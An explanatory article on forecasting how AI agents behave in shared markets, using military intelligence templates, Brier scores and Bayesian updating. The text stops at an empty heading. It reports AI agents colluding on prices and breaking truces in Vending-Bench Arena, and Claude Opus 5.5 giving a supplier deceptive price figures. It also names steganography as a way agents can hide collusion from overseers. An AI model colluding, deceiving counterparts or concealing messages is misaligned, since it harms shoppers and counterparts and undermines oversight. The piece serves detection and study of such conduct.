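# Forecasting the Strategies of AI Agents in Shared Environments

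## What is forecast, and what the forecaster can see

Forecasting the strategies of AI agents means predicting what AI systems will do when they act alongside one another, such as what prices they will post, which offers they will accept, and whether they will keep an agreement. The methods come from military intelligence, game theory and machine learning. This kind of forecasting does not cover when AI will reach a given level of capability.

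Suppose several companies sell bottled drinks through one online marketplace, and each uses an AI agent to set its prices. The marketplace operator wants to know whether these agents will compete, match one another's prices or agree on them. Andon Labs, which tests AI models by having them run small businesses, has set up a similar situation in its Vending-Bench Arena, where models from rival developers run vending machines at the same simulated location. The business magazine Inc. Russia described a round with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a third model, Kimi K3. The drinks cost $1.50 to buy, and Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. The others accepted, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus also cut its price to $2.14, Sol complained to the management and asked for a penalty. The models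 knew they were in a simulation, and the researchers treat such episodes as single observations, too few to rank the models by reliability.

### The terms

A learned agent is a system that acts towards a goal and whose behaviour comes mainly from training, not from hand-written rules. Most of the agents discussed here have a large language model at the centre. The scaffold is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model that make it an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the scaffold the harness and defines an agentic language model as the model plus the harness. The harness builds each prompt, processes the answer, calls outside tools and tracks the state of the task. It loops through reasoning, action and observation without a person directing each step.

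The scaffold can determine the result. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) put language-model sellers into a simulated market where the cheapest seller takes all the demand. Under one scaffold, the model saw the raw history of prices, including its rival's, and chose a single price every period. Two agents built this way could hold prices well above cost. Under another scaffold, the model saw a summary of the history and gave a probability distribution over possible prices once every 25 periods. When two of these agents competed, their prices drifted down towards the competitive level. A question about what a model will do is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scaffold.

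A policy is the rule, explicit or implicit, that gives an agent's probability of each action in each situation. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, write it as P(a | H), the probability that the agent takes action a after a history H of observations. For most language-model agents, this rule is implicit in the model's weights and the scaffold. The 25-period agent is a partial exception, since the model writes out its distribution over prices and the code draws each price from it.

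A strategy is an agent's plan or pattern of action over a whole interaction, including its responses to others. For example, "propose a floor and then sell a cent below it" is a strategy, while "post $2.14 today" is a single action. A course of action is one distinct way an agent could pursue its objective, described well enough for an observer to recognise it. The operator above is considering three. A shared environment is any setting in which one agent's actions change what the others observe or earn, as Sol's one-cent cut changed Opus's sales.

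Shared environments differ in how far the agents' interests coincide. In a cooperative setting, the agents gain and lose together, like warehouse robots with a joint target. In a strictly competitive setting, such as chess, one agent's gain is another's loss. Mixed-motive settings, which include most commerce, combine the two. Each seller wants the sale that a rival would otherwise get, yet all of them would earn more if prices stayed high. How a setting is classified also depends on whom the analyst counts as a player. A price agreement among sellers looks cooperative if only the sellers count, but less so if shoppers count too.

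### The next action, the strategy and the outcome

The narrowest thing to forecast is an agent's next action, such as whether a seller will cut its price tomorrow. The forecaster can check each prediction within a day, so making one daily for each of twenty sellers gives six hundred checked predictions in a month.

Forecasting a strategy is harder than forecasting a single move, because a forecaster who predicts many moves correctly may still miss the strategy. When the vending agents accepted the floor of $2.15, an agent that was going to keep the agreement and one that was going to undercut it could have sent the same message. Bichler and colleagues found a pattern they call anchor-and-harvest, in which one agent sets a high price, its rival learns to price just below it, and the first agent occasionally lowers its price for a short time to capture the demand. A forecaster who expects tomorrow's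 price to equal today's could be right on most days and still miss every one of these price cuts.

The operator, though, probably cares most about the outcome for the group, such as the average price shoppers pay, and this doesn't follow directly from the strategies either. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices and then broke 11 truces across its runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. An operator who correctly forecast that the agents would agree on prices would therefore still not have known what shoppers would pay.

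Studying one agent alone is also not enough to predict the group's outcome. In the experiments of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of language-model sellers colluded readily, but a language model paired with a Q-learning agent, a much simpler program that learns by trial and error from its rewards, did not. The language model tried to signal cooperation through its prices, and the Q-learning agent could not interpret the signal. The kind of variety among sellers seems to matter. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language models played all the buyers and sellers, and the sellers could message one another once a round. Groups that mixed different language models were not always less prone to collusion than groups built on a single one.

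A forecaster could have the probability for each agent right and still be far off about the group without knowing how the agents' choices are correlated. Suppose each of three sellers will hold a high price tomorrow with probability 0.8. The probability that all three hold it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, if they choose independently, but 0.8 if they always make the same choice.

### What the developer, the customer and the counterpart can see

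Forecasters differ greatly in what they can access. An agent's developer can copy it and run it in a test environment as often as the budget allows (one complete run is called a rollout). The developer can also change one component at a time and read the agent's written reasoning and private notes.

Because AI agents can be copied, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) could run four versions of the same market in parallel. In each, Claude agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. In two versions every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The people and their goods stayed the same, so the effect of the model was clear. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for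 $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices. Participants saw the results without knowing which model had represented them, and they rated the Opus and Haiku deals as equally fair.

But Anthropic controlled every agent in that market. The developer of one seller in the operator's marketplace can copy only its own agent and has to invent stand-ins for the rivals. A language model fared so differently against another language model than against a Q-learning agent that a badly chosen stand-in could reverse the forecast.

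A customer may be able to query an agent but not copy it. A retailer that rents a pricing agent might give it the same price history a hundred times and count how often it cuts the price. This gives a fair estimate of the agent's policy in the situations the retailer tests. If the service allows long sessions, the retailer can also run the agent in small simulated markets. The retailer cannot see the weights, and often cannot see the prompts. The vendor may also update the model between testing and use. If the product runs the model inside a scaffold, querying the model alone tests a different agent.

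A counterpart sees only the agent's public behaviour: prices, offers, messages, and whether the goods arrived. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) forecasts the decisions of unfamiliar bargaining agents from this position, using a few of their past games. A counterpart can use this sort of opponent modelling, which infers an agent's policy or strategy from its record. It can also use game-theoretic prediction, if it has a decent idea of what the other side gains from each result, and the templates of intelligence analysis, which describe each course of action in advance so that an observer can recognise it early. Customers and developers can use all of these methods too, but unlike a counterpart, they can also put the agent into a situation and see what happens.

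Private access to an agent can reveal much more than its public messages do. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reproduces an email in which Claude Opus 5.5 gave a new supplier what it presented as the approximate prices its previous distributor had charged. Every figure was 78% to 80% of the true price. Andon Labs could establish this because it had the real prices and the model's reasoning, while the supplier had only a plausible list of prices for soda and crisps.

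A marketplace operator sees more than any single seller because every listing passes through its system, but it sees only each agent's outward behavior. It could require more information as a condition of entry. The evidence from Bichler and colleagues suggests that the prompt and the model's name would not be enough. The operator would also want to know how often the agent sets a price, what form its answer takes, what history it receives and whether that history includes rivals' prices.

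### Why a forecast is a probability

Even a developer with full access should give a forecast as a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible result. One reason is that the same agent can get different results on the same task. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the single-player version of the vending test, lists Opus 5 at $11,181.87 ± $2,094 over five runs. An agent can also be random by design, for example if its code draws its prices from a distribution. The forecaster also lacks some information, especially about the other agents.

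The operator also needs a numerical probability to decide whether to act. If an investigation costs $10,000 and would prevent $100,000 of harm from a price agreement, it is worth running whenever the probability of an agreement is above 0.1. "They will probably compete" could mean that this probability is 0.05, which is too low to justify investigating, or 0.4, which is high enough.

The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, let p be the forecast probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is

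(p − o)²

and the forecaster's overall score is the average over all forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 when the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 when it does not. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 every time, which makes a convenient mark to beat. For rare events that mark is too easy: if agreements form in 2% of markets, a forecaster who always answers 0.02 will average about 0.02 without knowing anything about a particular market.

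The score rewards honesty. If the true probability of the event is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and the forecaster can do nothing about the last term. The rest is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. So for an agent that really does cut its price on 80% of such days, the best possible average is 0.16. Claiming certainty would raise it to 0.20.

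With more than two possible results, the forecaster squares the error for each and adds the squares. If the operator gives a probability of 0.5 to competing, 0.3 to matching and 0.2 to agreeing, and the agents match, the score is 0.25 + 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.78. This was Brier's original form. For a yes-or-no event, it gives twice the score of the simpler version, so a reader comparing published scores should check which one the researchers used.

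The vending agent Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its arena games. A forecaster could reasonably have given a 0.95 probability that its successor, Opus 5.5, would do the same in any given game. But Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times in the next round and never took part, so each of those forecasts would have scored 0.9025, close to the worst possible score. The rivals had also changed, to GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, and there were only four games, so the new model may not account for all of the difference. A forecaster who had allowed for the effects of a new model and new rivals would have given a probability well below 0.95.

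Many studies instead report AUC, short for "area under the curve", where the curve plots correct alarms against false ones. AUC is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher number to a randomly chosen case in which the event happened than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ordering scores 1 and guesswork scores 0.5. In the bargaining games of Shapira and colleagues, the best predictor of whether an agent would accept an offer reached 0.831 after 16 past games, compared with 0.500 for a version that received only a marker of the agent's identity.

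AUC depends on the order of the forecasts, not their size. Suppose an agent accepts two offers whose forecast probabilities of acceptance were 0.9 and 0.6, and rejects two whose forecasts were 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four pairs of one accepted and one rejected offer, three are in the right order, so AUC is 0.75. The Brier score is 0.175. Halving every forecast leaves the AUC unchanged but worsens the Brier score to about 0.231. AUC is enough for an operator who only has to decide which sellers to look at first, but deciding whether to look at all requires accurate probabilities.

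### Forecasts and explanations

Both measures apply only to forecasts recorded before the event. Explanations are much easier to produce afterwards. When Sol undercut the price floor it had proposed, an observer could explain that charging $2.14 is very profitable when an agreement holds everyone else at $2.15. If Sol had kept to the floor, the observer could have said just as confidently that a stable price was in its long-term interest. Reasoning that can explain either result does not help predict which one will occur. A forecast has to assign a probability to each result before the outcome is known, and it has to define the event precisely enough that nobody can dispute later whether it happened.

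A good explanation of how agents behaved can also be used to forecast what they will do. Bichler and colleagues wrote a simple algorithm to imitate their 25-period agents. It keeps most of the previous price distribution, shifts weight towards recently profitable prices, and avoids prices above the current range, except for a few slightly higher ones. The algorithm explains runs that have already finished. If someone runs it against a rival the agents have not met and records the result before the agents play, that result is a forecast and can turn out wrong.

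What agents write about themselves can also contain both predictions and explanations. A seller in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* wrote that it would maintain a price of 1.55 because stable pricing fosters cooperation. Anyone who can see the next few rounds can check the predicted price, but the stated reason may or may not describe what produced it.

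## Templates of possible courses of action

The marketplace operator needs a list of what the sellers' agents might do before it can estimate how likely each action is. Armies draw up such lists about their enemies, and the U.S. Army's *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019), a manual for intelligence staff, explains how. One of its examples comes from *The Defence of Duffer's Drift*, Ernest Swinton's story about a British platoon guarding a river crossing in the Boer War. In the Army's version, a Boer intelligence officer works out what the inexperienced British lieutenant could do with his 50 soldiers. The lieutenant could leave the crossing undefended until the next day and dig in at a small enclosure on the other side, fortify the village overlooking the crossing, or put his men in the riverbed, contrary to British doctrine. The officer thinks the riverbed is the least likely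 option but keeps it on the list because it would be very dangerous to the Boer plan. He then asks for scouts to check the riverbed and the village.

The U.S. Army amended its manual ATP 2-01.3 in January 2021 and again in January 2024, when it renamed the process "intelligence preparation of the operational environment". The Army seems to have revised the manual without replacing it, since The Lightning Press' *Previous Editions (Limited Stock)*, a military publisher's catalogue, lists the 2024 text as the second change. According to a bookseller's summary of *ATP 2-01.3 Intelligence Preparation of the Operational Environment* (2024), the revision updated terms, tables and figures but kept the process's four steps. The last two, evaluating the adversary and working out its courses of action, are the useful ones for forecasting AI agents.

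### The military method

Analysts begin with a threat template, which shows how the adversary prefers to carry out one type of operation, such as an ambush or a defence, when terrain and weather don't constrain it. They build it from the adversary's doctrine, its training practices and its past operations, looking for regular timings, distances and groupings. The template shows units two levels down, so one for a battalion shows where its platoons would be. Analysts also describe the adversary's preferred tactics, its peculiarities (a fuel shortage, for example) and its options if the operation goes well or badly. An army whose attack begins to falter might commit its reserves, and if the attack fails outright it might switch to a hasty defence.

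The analysts then fit the template to the actual terrain to produce a situation template. In one of the U.S. Army's examples, an adversary likes to place its positions 1 to 1.5 kilometres apart, but the terrain forces it to spread them further to protect its flanks. In another, an adversary prefers to attack along fast routes and avoid towns, so it may take a slower route if the fastest one passes through a town. The analysts mentally play the operation through until it succeeds or fails, marking how far they expect the adversary to have advanced by each time and where it could change course. The Army uses these points to build event templates, which show collectors where to look.

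Listing every available course is harder than drawing any one of them. The Army suggests starting from the functions an operation requires. Some part of the force has to achieve the objective, while other parts make this possible by tying down defenders or watching for reinforcements. These functions stay much the same from one battle to another, but the means vary. The watcher may be an infantry platoon with thermal sensors in one place and a civilian with a mobile phone at a third-floor window in another. An analyst who knows that somebody has to keep watch can look for the watcher without having seen that arrangement before.

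Each course on the list must pass the five tests that the Army applies to its own plans. A course is feasible if the adversary has the time, space and resources for it, and acceptable if the adversary would judge the likely gain worth the losses and risk. It is suitable if it would achieve the adversary's objective. It is distinguishable if it differs substantially from the other courses, and complete if it covers the operation from beginning to end. The description of each course must also state who would act (including any outside supporters), what they would do, the earliest they could start, and where, how and why they would act.

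The staff ranks the valid courses from most to least likely and also decides which would be the most dangerous. It generally assumes that an adversary prefers the greatest advantage for the least risk, although the adversary may accept more risk to get what it wants. The staff rarely has time to draw a situation template for every course, so the Army asks for at least two, one for the most likely course and one for the most dangerous, though these are sometimes the same course.

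The U.S. Army says that "it is impossible to predict what COA the threat will choose", where COA means course of action. Taken literally, this would make ranking the courses pointless, since a ranking is already a weak prediction. More sensibly, the Army then advises commanders to prepare mainly for the most likely course and keep contingency plans for the others.

The Army also warns that its doctrinal terms can bias the analysis of irregular threats, which include insurgents, drug cartels and militant groups. An analyst who thinks in terms of commanders and end states may look for a headquarters that a loose network doesn't have. The Army therefore advises staff to set familiar terms aside where necessary and develop new criteria for each irregular threat.

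### Fitting the method to AI agents

The warning applies at least as strongly to a pricing agent, which has no doctrine, morale or commander in the military sense. The method can still work if the analyst finds substitutes for the adversary's objectives and capabilities and for the terrain.

An agent's instructions and the behaviour its training rewarded are proxies for its objectives. The instructions are the easier of the two to work with, but they don't settle what the agent is trying to do. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describe a "specification-execution gap" between what someone meant by an instruction and how the agent interpreted it while running. A retailer who writes "protect our margins" may mean that the agent should never sell below cost, but the agent might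 take it as a reason to accept a rival's price floor. It makes sense to write down both readings and work out which courses of action each would support.

Training incentives are harder to establish, particularly for the operator, who may not know which model a seller uses. If a developer trained its model on business simulations that rewarded only the final bank balance, that is a reason to keep price agreements on the list, but it is weak evidence about what the agent will do in a particular market.

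Tools and permissions stand in for capabilities. The Army writes capabilities as plain statements of what an adversary can do, such as "The criminal organization has the ability to pay off local law enforcement agencies." For a seller's agent, the equivalents might be:

- The agent can change any of its prices once an hour.
- The agent can read rivals' prices but not their sales.
- The agent can send email to addresses outside the marketplace.

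The Army warns analysts against considering only conventional forces and against overstating what the adversary can do. Both mistakes are easy to make with AI agents. An analyst who lists only an agent's official tools may miss that an agent with a web browser can leave a message for a rival through an ordinary contact form. But a list of everything a language model could conceivably do would be too long to use.

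The marketplace's rules, its communication channels and the other agents take the place of terrain. One of these rules is how often sellers can change their prices. Suppose three sellers buy a drink for $1.50 and charge $2.15, shoppers buy 300 bottles a day from whoever is cheapest, and sellers split the sales equally when their prices are equal. Each seller earns $65 a day. A seller that cuts its price to $2.14 takes all the sales and earns $192 a day until the others respond. If the others can respond only the next day, the cut brings in an extra $127. If they respond within an hour, it brings in about $5. The same agents with the same instructions have much less reason to undercut one another in the faster market.

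Other agents are hard to treat as terrain because they respond to what an agent does. The Army's rule for several adversaries in one area helps here. The staff develops courses of action for the command as a whole if the adversaries operate under one command, and for each adversary if their objectives compete. Sellers with different owners belong in the second category, at least at first. But only a group can carry out an agreement, so the operator needs a list of courses for the group as well as a description of what each agent would do under each course.

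Analysts should also take care to separate a general template from a fitted one. An army may have a written doctrine that describes its preferences in general terms, but most of the evidence about a language-model agent comes from watching it in a particular setting. A template based on a single simulated market has that market's rules built into it. To make a general template, the analyst needs records from several different markets and should keep only what recurs. The scaffold belongs in the general template because it is part of the agent and moves with it between settings. The two-levels-down rule carries over, so a template of a retailer would show its pricing agent and any sub-agents that estimate demand or check the results.

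### Borrowing from classifications of failure

Since AI agents have no field manuals, analysts can start their templates from published classifications of how groups of agents go wrong. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how far the agents' objectives agree. This gives three kinds of failure:

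- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same objective fail to cooperate.
- **Conflict:** agents with different but overlapping objectives fail to cooperate, and end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate in a setting where people want them to compete, such as a market.

A failure in one of their experiments can be turned into a template. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5 on driving rules, one on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and the other on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. In 40 simulations, the specialised models failed to clear a path 31 times, compared with twice for the unspecialised models. In the template, two agents share a goal, but each has learned a different convention and neither has a chance to find out which one the other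 follows. In the marketplace, this could happen to a retailer that runs two agents selling the same drink under separate listings. If each has learned to stay just below the cheapest competing listing, they could repeatedly undercut each other overnight at their owner's expense.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about others. More capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse, because those problems arise from the agents' objectives. An operator who reuses a list of possible courses of action from an earlier generation of models should therefore reconsider the probability of each, even if the list still looks right.

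Reid and colleagues give more of the detail that a template needs. They distinguish risk factors, which are conditions that make failure more likely, from failure modes, which are specific ways of failing. For each risk factor, they say when it applies and which failures it can lead to. For example, "model monoculture", where several agents share a base model, training background or prompt, can lead to false consensus, because agents with the same blind spots confirm one another's mistakes. It can also lead to cascading failures, because one agent's error passes through the others unnoticed. An analyst can use such an entry as the outline of a template, with a condition to check, a mechanism and a result.

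Cemri and colleagues found that roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. Barrak studied a chain of three agents (a planner, an executor and a critic) and found that a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and that the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. These results help an operator decide which failures to look for first. But the one-in-three figure is a share of failures, so the operator can't use it to estimate how often a system will fail.

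Where the agents meet also affects which templates apply. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared environments with common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A marketplace is normally a shared environment, where participants' differing incentives add risks that a single company's internal agents don't face. If the sellers' agents can also email one another outside the marketplace, the operator's rules may not cover those emails.

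Classifications of failure are incomplete as lists of possible courses of action because they leave out everything that goes well. An analyst who copied only the failure modes would omit price competition, which is perhaps the most ordinary thing that sellers do. Price competition is not a failure from the operator's point of view, though the sellers might well call a price war a conflict. It can also be unclear where cooperation becomes collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) calls this the "boundary problem", an open challenge it takes from a review by Idowu and colleagues of ways to prevent collusion. For example, two sellers help shoppers when they agree on a common format for delivery times, but they collude if they use the same messages to settle a minimum price.

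### The marketplace's courses

The operator can find the main courses of action by asking what the sellers would need to do to keep prices high. They would have to arrive at a high price, notice when somebody cut it, and make cutting unattractive. Public listings let them notice a cut, and quickly cutting their own prices in response makes undercutting less profitable. They can arrive at the high price either by discussing it or by watching and following one another, and these are two separate courses. The third course is competition, in which the sellers don't keep prices high.

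| | Price competition | Silent price matching | Explicit agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Each agent separately | At least two agents responding to each other's listings | At least two agents, possibly with their owners' knowledge |
| What | Win sales by charging less | Keep prices high without discussing them | Keep prices high on terms the agents have discussed |
| When | From the first listing | Usually once the agents have seen how the others respond | As soon as the agents can exchange messages |
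| Where | Public listings | Public listings | Messages, then public listings |
| How | Undercut rivals, down towards cost | Follow increases and answer cuts with cuts | Propose a price, accept it, and watch for cheating |
| Why | More sales | More profit per bottle | More profit per bottle, with less guesswork about the price |

Agents built on the same model might also choose the same high price on the first day, before they have seen any response.

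These descriptions are still too loose to score. For a forecast covering 30 days, the operator could count an explicit agreement whenever one seller proposes a price or a price floor in a message and another accepts. It could count silent matching if there is no such exchange and, on at least 20 days, all the prices are above $1.90 and within five cents of one another. Competition would mean no such exchange and a lowest price below $1.70 on at least 20 days. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but no month can satisfy more than one definition. The broken price floor in the vending test would count as an explicit agreement, and a complete description of that course has to include Sol's one-cent cut as an option. The anchor-and-harvest pattern, where one seller sets a high price and occasionally dips below its rival, could be counted as silent matching under these rules. An operator who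 cares about the difference would need to list it separately.

The five tests can rule out courses or expose problems with them. Explicit agreement is feasible only if the agents have some way to communicate. A marketplace without private messages makes it harder, although agents with email or web access may get around that. Whether explicit agreement is acceptable depends on the agent's instructions and training, and can change between versions of one model, as it seems to have done between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in the vending arena. Suitability depends on the agent's objective. An agent told to maximise profit could pursue any of the three courses, but silent matching would do little to help one told to win as many customers as possible.

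Distinguishability is the hardest criterion to meet. Silent matching and explicit agreement can produce identical prices, so someone who sees only the listings can't tell them apart. The operator can tell them apart by reading the agents' messages, unless the agents hide what they are saying. Hammond and colleagues list steganography, the practice of concealing a message inside innocent-looking content, as a form of collusion. A forecaster without access to the messages would do better to merge the two courses into a single entry for high prices. The operator has good reason to keep them separate, because American and European competition law prohibits sellers from agreeing on prices but does not generally prohibit one seller from independently following another's.

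### The most likely and the most dangerous

The Army's ranking puts the courses of action in order but doesn't show how far apart they are, so the operator also has to estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do.

Suppose the operator gives competition a probability of 0.45, silent matching 0.27 and explicit agreement 0.18, and leaves 0.10 for anything else. It estimates that explicit agreement would cost shoppers $100,000, silent matching $80,000 and competition nothing. Competition is then the most likely course, and explicit agreement is the most dangerous. If the operator follows the Army's minimum and develops only these two, it will leave out silent matching, which has the highest expected harm at 0.27 × $80,000 = $21,600, compared with 0.18 × $100,000 = $18,000 for explicit agreement. The Army settles for two templates because its staff is short of time, a reason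 that applies less to an operator with a month to prepare.

The U.S. Army also defines the most dangerous course largely as the one that most threatens the friendly commander's plan. The operator can likewise judge danger in relation to its own precautions. If it plans to catch price-fixing by scanning messages for talk of prices, the plan works best against an explicit agreement and does nothing about silent matching. Silent matching may then be the more dangerous course, even though it would cost shoppers somewhat less. If the operator also limits how quickly sellers can respond to one another's prices, the ranking may change again, and so may the agents' behaviour.

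### None of these

The fourth entry on the operator's list is "none of these". It would cover a month in which prices swing between $1.60 and $2.20 with no messages, or one in which two agents with the same owner undercut each other while everyone else stays at $2.15. It would also cover malfunctions. For example, a sub-agent might misread a supplier's invoice and report a cost of 15 cents instead of $1.50, and the pricing agent might then advertise drinks at 20 cents until the stock runs out.

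The list needs an entry for courses of action the operator has not thought of, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Without it, the operator has to divide all of the probability among the courses it has listed, which amounts to claiming that the list is complete. Researchers do not claim this for their own classifications. Hammond and colleagues say that their risk factors are not necessarily exhaustive, and Reid and colleagues describe their selection as "selective rather than exhaustive". Omitting the entry also distorts how the operator reads new evidence. If the only choices are competition, matching and agreement, the operator has to count every strange observation in favour of whichever one fits it least badly.

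Including the entry costs little. In the example used earlier to explain the Brier score, the operator gave competition 0.5, matching 0.3 and agreement 0.2, with nothing left over. The probabilities of 0.45, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.10 come from reducing each of those by a tenth and giving what is left to the fourth entry. Here are the scores for both forecasts, using Brier's original form, in which lower is better:

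| What happens | Three entries | Four entries |
|---|---|---|
| Price competition | 0.380 | 0.418 |
| Silent price matching | 0.780 | 0.778 |
| Explicit agreement | 0.980 | 0.958 |
| None of these | 1.380 | 1.118 |

The operator loses about 0.04 if the sellers compete, and gains about 0.26 if they do something that it didn't foresee.

The right probability for the fourth entry depends on how often earlier lists failed to cover the outcome. If that happened in two out of twenty comparable markets, 0.10 is a reasonable starting point. A new model or a new set of tools would justify a higher figure, because the earlier markets would then be a poorer guide.

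There are good reasons to keep the probability of the fourth entry modest, though not to set it at zero. The entry isn't really a course of action, because the six questions can't be answered for it and nobody can prepare a specific response to it. A forecaster could also give it a probability of 0.6 and never be badly wrong about anything in particular. For these reasons, the forecaster should also write down exactly what would count as each named course before the forecast begins. When the fourth entry does come up, the operator should find out what the agents did and, if it could happen again, give it a template of its own.

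## Decision points and the signs that tell courses apart

In the first days of a forecast, the three courses the operator has named can look the same. Sellers might all charge $2.15 whether they are about to compete, match or agree. The operator needs to know when the courses will start to look different and what it would see then. U.S. Army analysts work this out before the adversary moves, using an event template and an event matrix.

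### Event templates and event matrices

To make an event template, analysts lay the situation templates for the different courses over one another and look for where they diverge. If every course sends the enemy down the same road for the first ten kilometres, the first junction after that is the earliest place a scout could learn much about which course the enemy has chosen. The analysts mark the junction as a named area of interest and write down what would confirm or rule out each course there, and when it should happen. The finished template also shows the enemy's likely decision points and expected progress over time.

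The event matrix puts the same information in a table, listing the indicators for each named area and when they should appear. Marine Corps University's *2-18 Event Temp/Matrix*, a training page, describes the matrix as a way to compare what the enemy can do with what he is doing, and so predict his next move. An empty area is also evidence. If one course needs engineers at a river by dawn and nobody is there at noon, that course has become less likely.

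The Army's indicators of a coming attack include massed artillery and lanes cleared through the enemy's own obstacles. The list counts both rehearsals and the end of rehearsals as signs of an attack. Units rehearse and then stop shortly before they move, so the matrix has to record when each sign appears. Increased radio traffic and radio silence are also both on the list, but they are harder to use because the analyst has to know how much traffic is normal, and the extra traffic may be a deception.

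In the marketplace, the "places" are the message channel and the listings, and the useful times are those just after something has disturbed the prices. An event matrix for the sellers might look like this:

| What to watch | When | Price competition | Silent price matching | Explicit agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between sellers | From the first day | No talk of prices | No talk of prices | One agent proposes a price and another accepts |
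| Listings after one seller raises its price | The next few price changes | Rivals stay low and take the sales | Rivals follow, perhaps after a delay | Prices rise together |
| Listings after one seller cuts its price | The next few price changes | Rivals cut further | Rivals match the cut, then prices drift back up | Rivals match the cut and complain in messages |
| Listings after the wholesale price falls | Within a week | Prices fall | Prices stay put | Prices stay put, or the agents discuss a new floor |

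The listings mainly help to separate competition from the other two courses.

### The sellers' decisions and the operator's

The decision points on the event template are the adversary's. The Army records its own on a separate decision support template, which shows where and when the commander will have to commit artillery, troops or jamming equipment, and links each commitment to a time or an enemy action.

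A seller's agent reaches a decision point when a rival proposes a price floor. The operator reaches one when it must choose whether to investigate or switch off messaging, and it must choose early enough for the response to work. Suppose a price agreement would cost shoppers $100,000, spread evenly over 30 days, and the operator needs two days to get approval for any action. If it asks for approval only when the agreement begins, shoppers lose about $6,700 before it can act.

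The Army also notes that a side able to predict the enemy's decision points can influence when and where they arise. The marketplace operator can do this easily because it sets the rules. It could cut its commission on all drinks on a chosen Monday and see which sellers pass on the saving. Competing sellers would probably lower their prices within days, while sellers that were matching each other's prices or had agreed on a price would have less reason to.

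### Weighing an indicator

Most indicators are possible under every course, so the operator has to estimate how much each should change its mind. Bayes' rule gives the answer. For a course C and an observed event E,

P(C | E) = P(C) × P(E | C) ÷ Σ P(C′) × P(E | C′)

where the sum runs over all the courses. P(C) is the probability of the course before the observation, called the prior, and P(E | C) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing E if the agents are following that course.

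Suppose the operator of a new market assigns prior probabilities of 0.6 to competition, 0.3 to silent matching and 0.1 to explicit agreement. All the sellers post identical prices for three rounds, and then one of them sends a message proposing a price floor. These numbers are invented, and the example omits a fourth possibility, "none of these", to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Prior | Likelihood of identical prices | Probability after identical prices | Likelihood of the message | Probability after the message |
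|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price competition | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Silent price matching | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Explicit agreement | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.6 | 0.80 |

For the first step, the operator multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.06, 0.21 and 0.08. Dividing each of these by their sum, 0.35, gives the new probabilities. The second step repeats this with the new probabilities as priors.

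The ratio between likelihoods determines how well a sign separates two courses. Identical prices are seven times as probable under matching as under competition, and eight times as probable under agreement, so they are strong evidence against competition. They barely help to separate agreement from matching, because they are only 1.14 times as probable under agreement. The message separates those two better, because it is twelve times as probable under agreement as under matching.

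The operator shouldn't necessarily wait for the message, which is the most telling piece of evidence, because the decision point comes before it. In the earlier example, the investigation breaks even at a probability of 0.1, which is where the operator started. After three rounds of identical prices, the probability has already risen to 0.23.

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the course is known, seeing identical prices doesn't change the probability of seeing the message. This could easily be false, for example if the message came first and caused the identical prices. A more common mistake is to count one piece of evidence several times. Suppose identical prices in a single round have likelihoods of 0.3, 0.85 and 0.9 under the three courses. An operator that treats three such rounds as independent will cube these numbers and conclude that competition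 has a probability of 0.06. But sellers often leave their prices unchanged from one round to the next, so the second and third rounds add less evidence than the first. The table therefore gives the three rounds together a likelihood of 0.1 under competition, and competition keeps a probability of 0.17.

If no message arrives, the operator should update on that too. The likelihoods of silence are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.4, which lowers the probability of explicit agreement from 0.23 to 0.11. This assumes that the operator would have seen a proposal. If the agents can email one another outside the marketplace, silence inside it is much weaker evidence against an agreement.

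### Returning to the same moment

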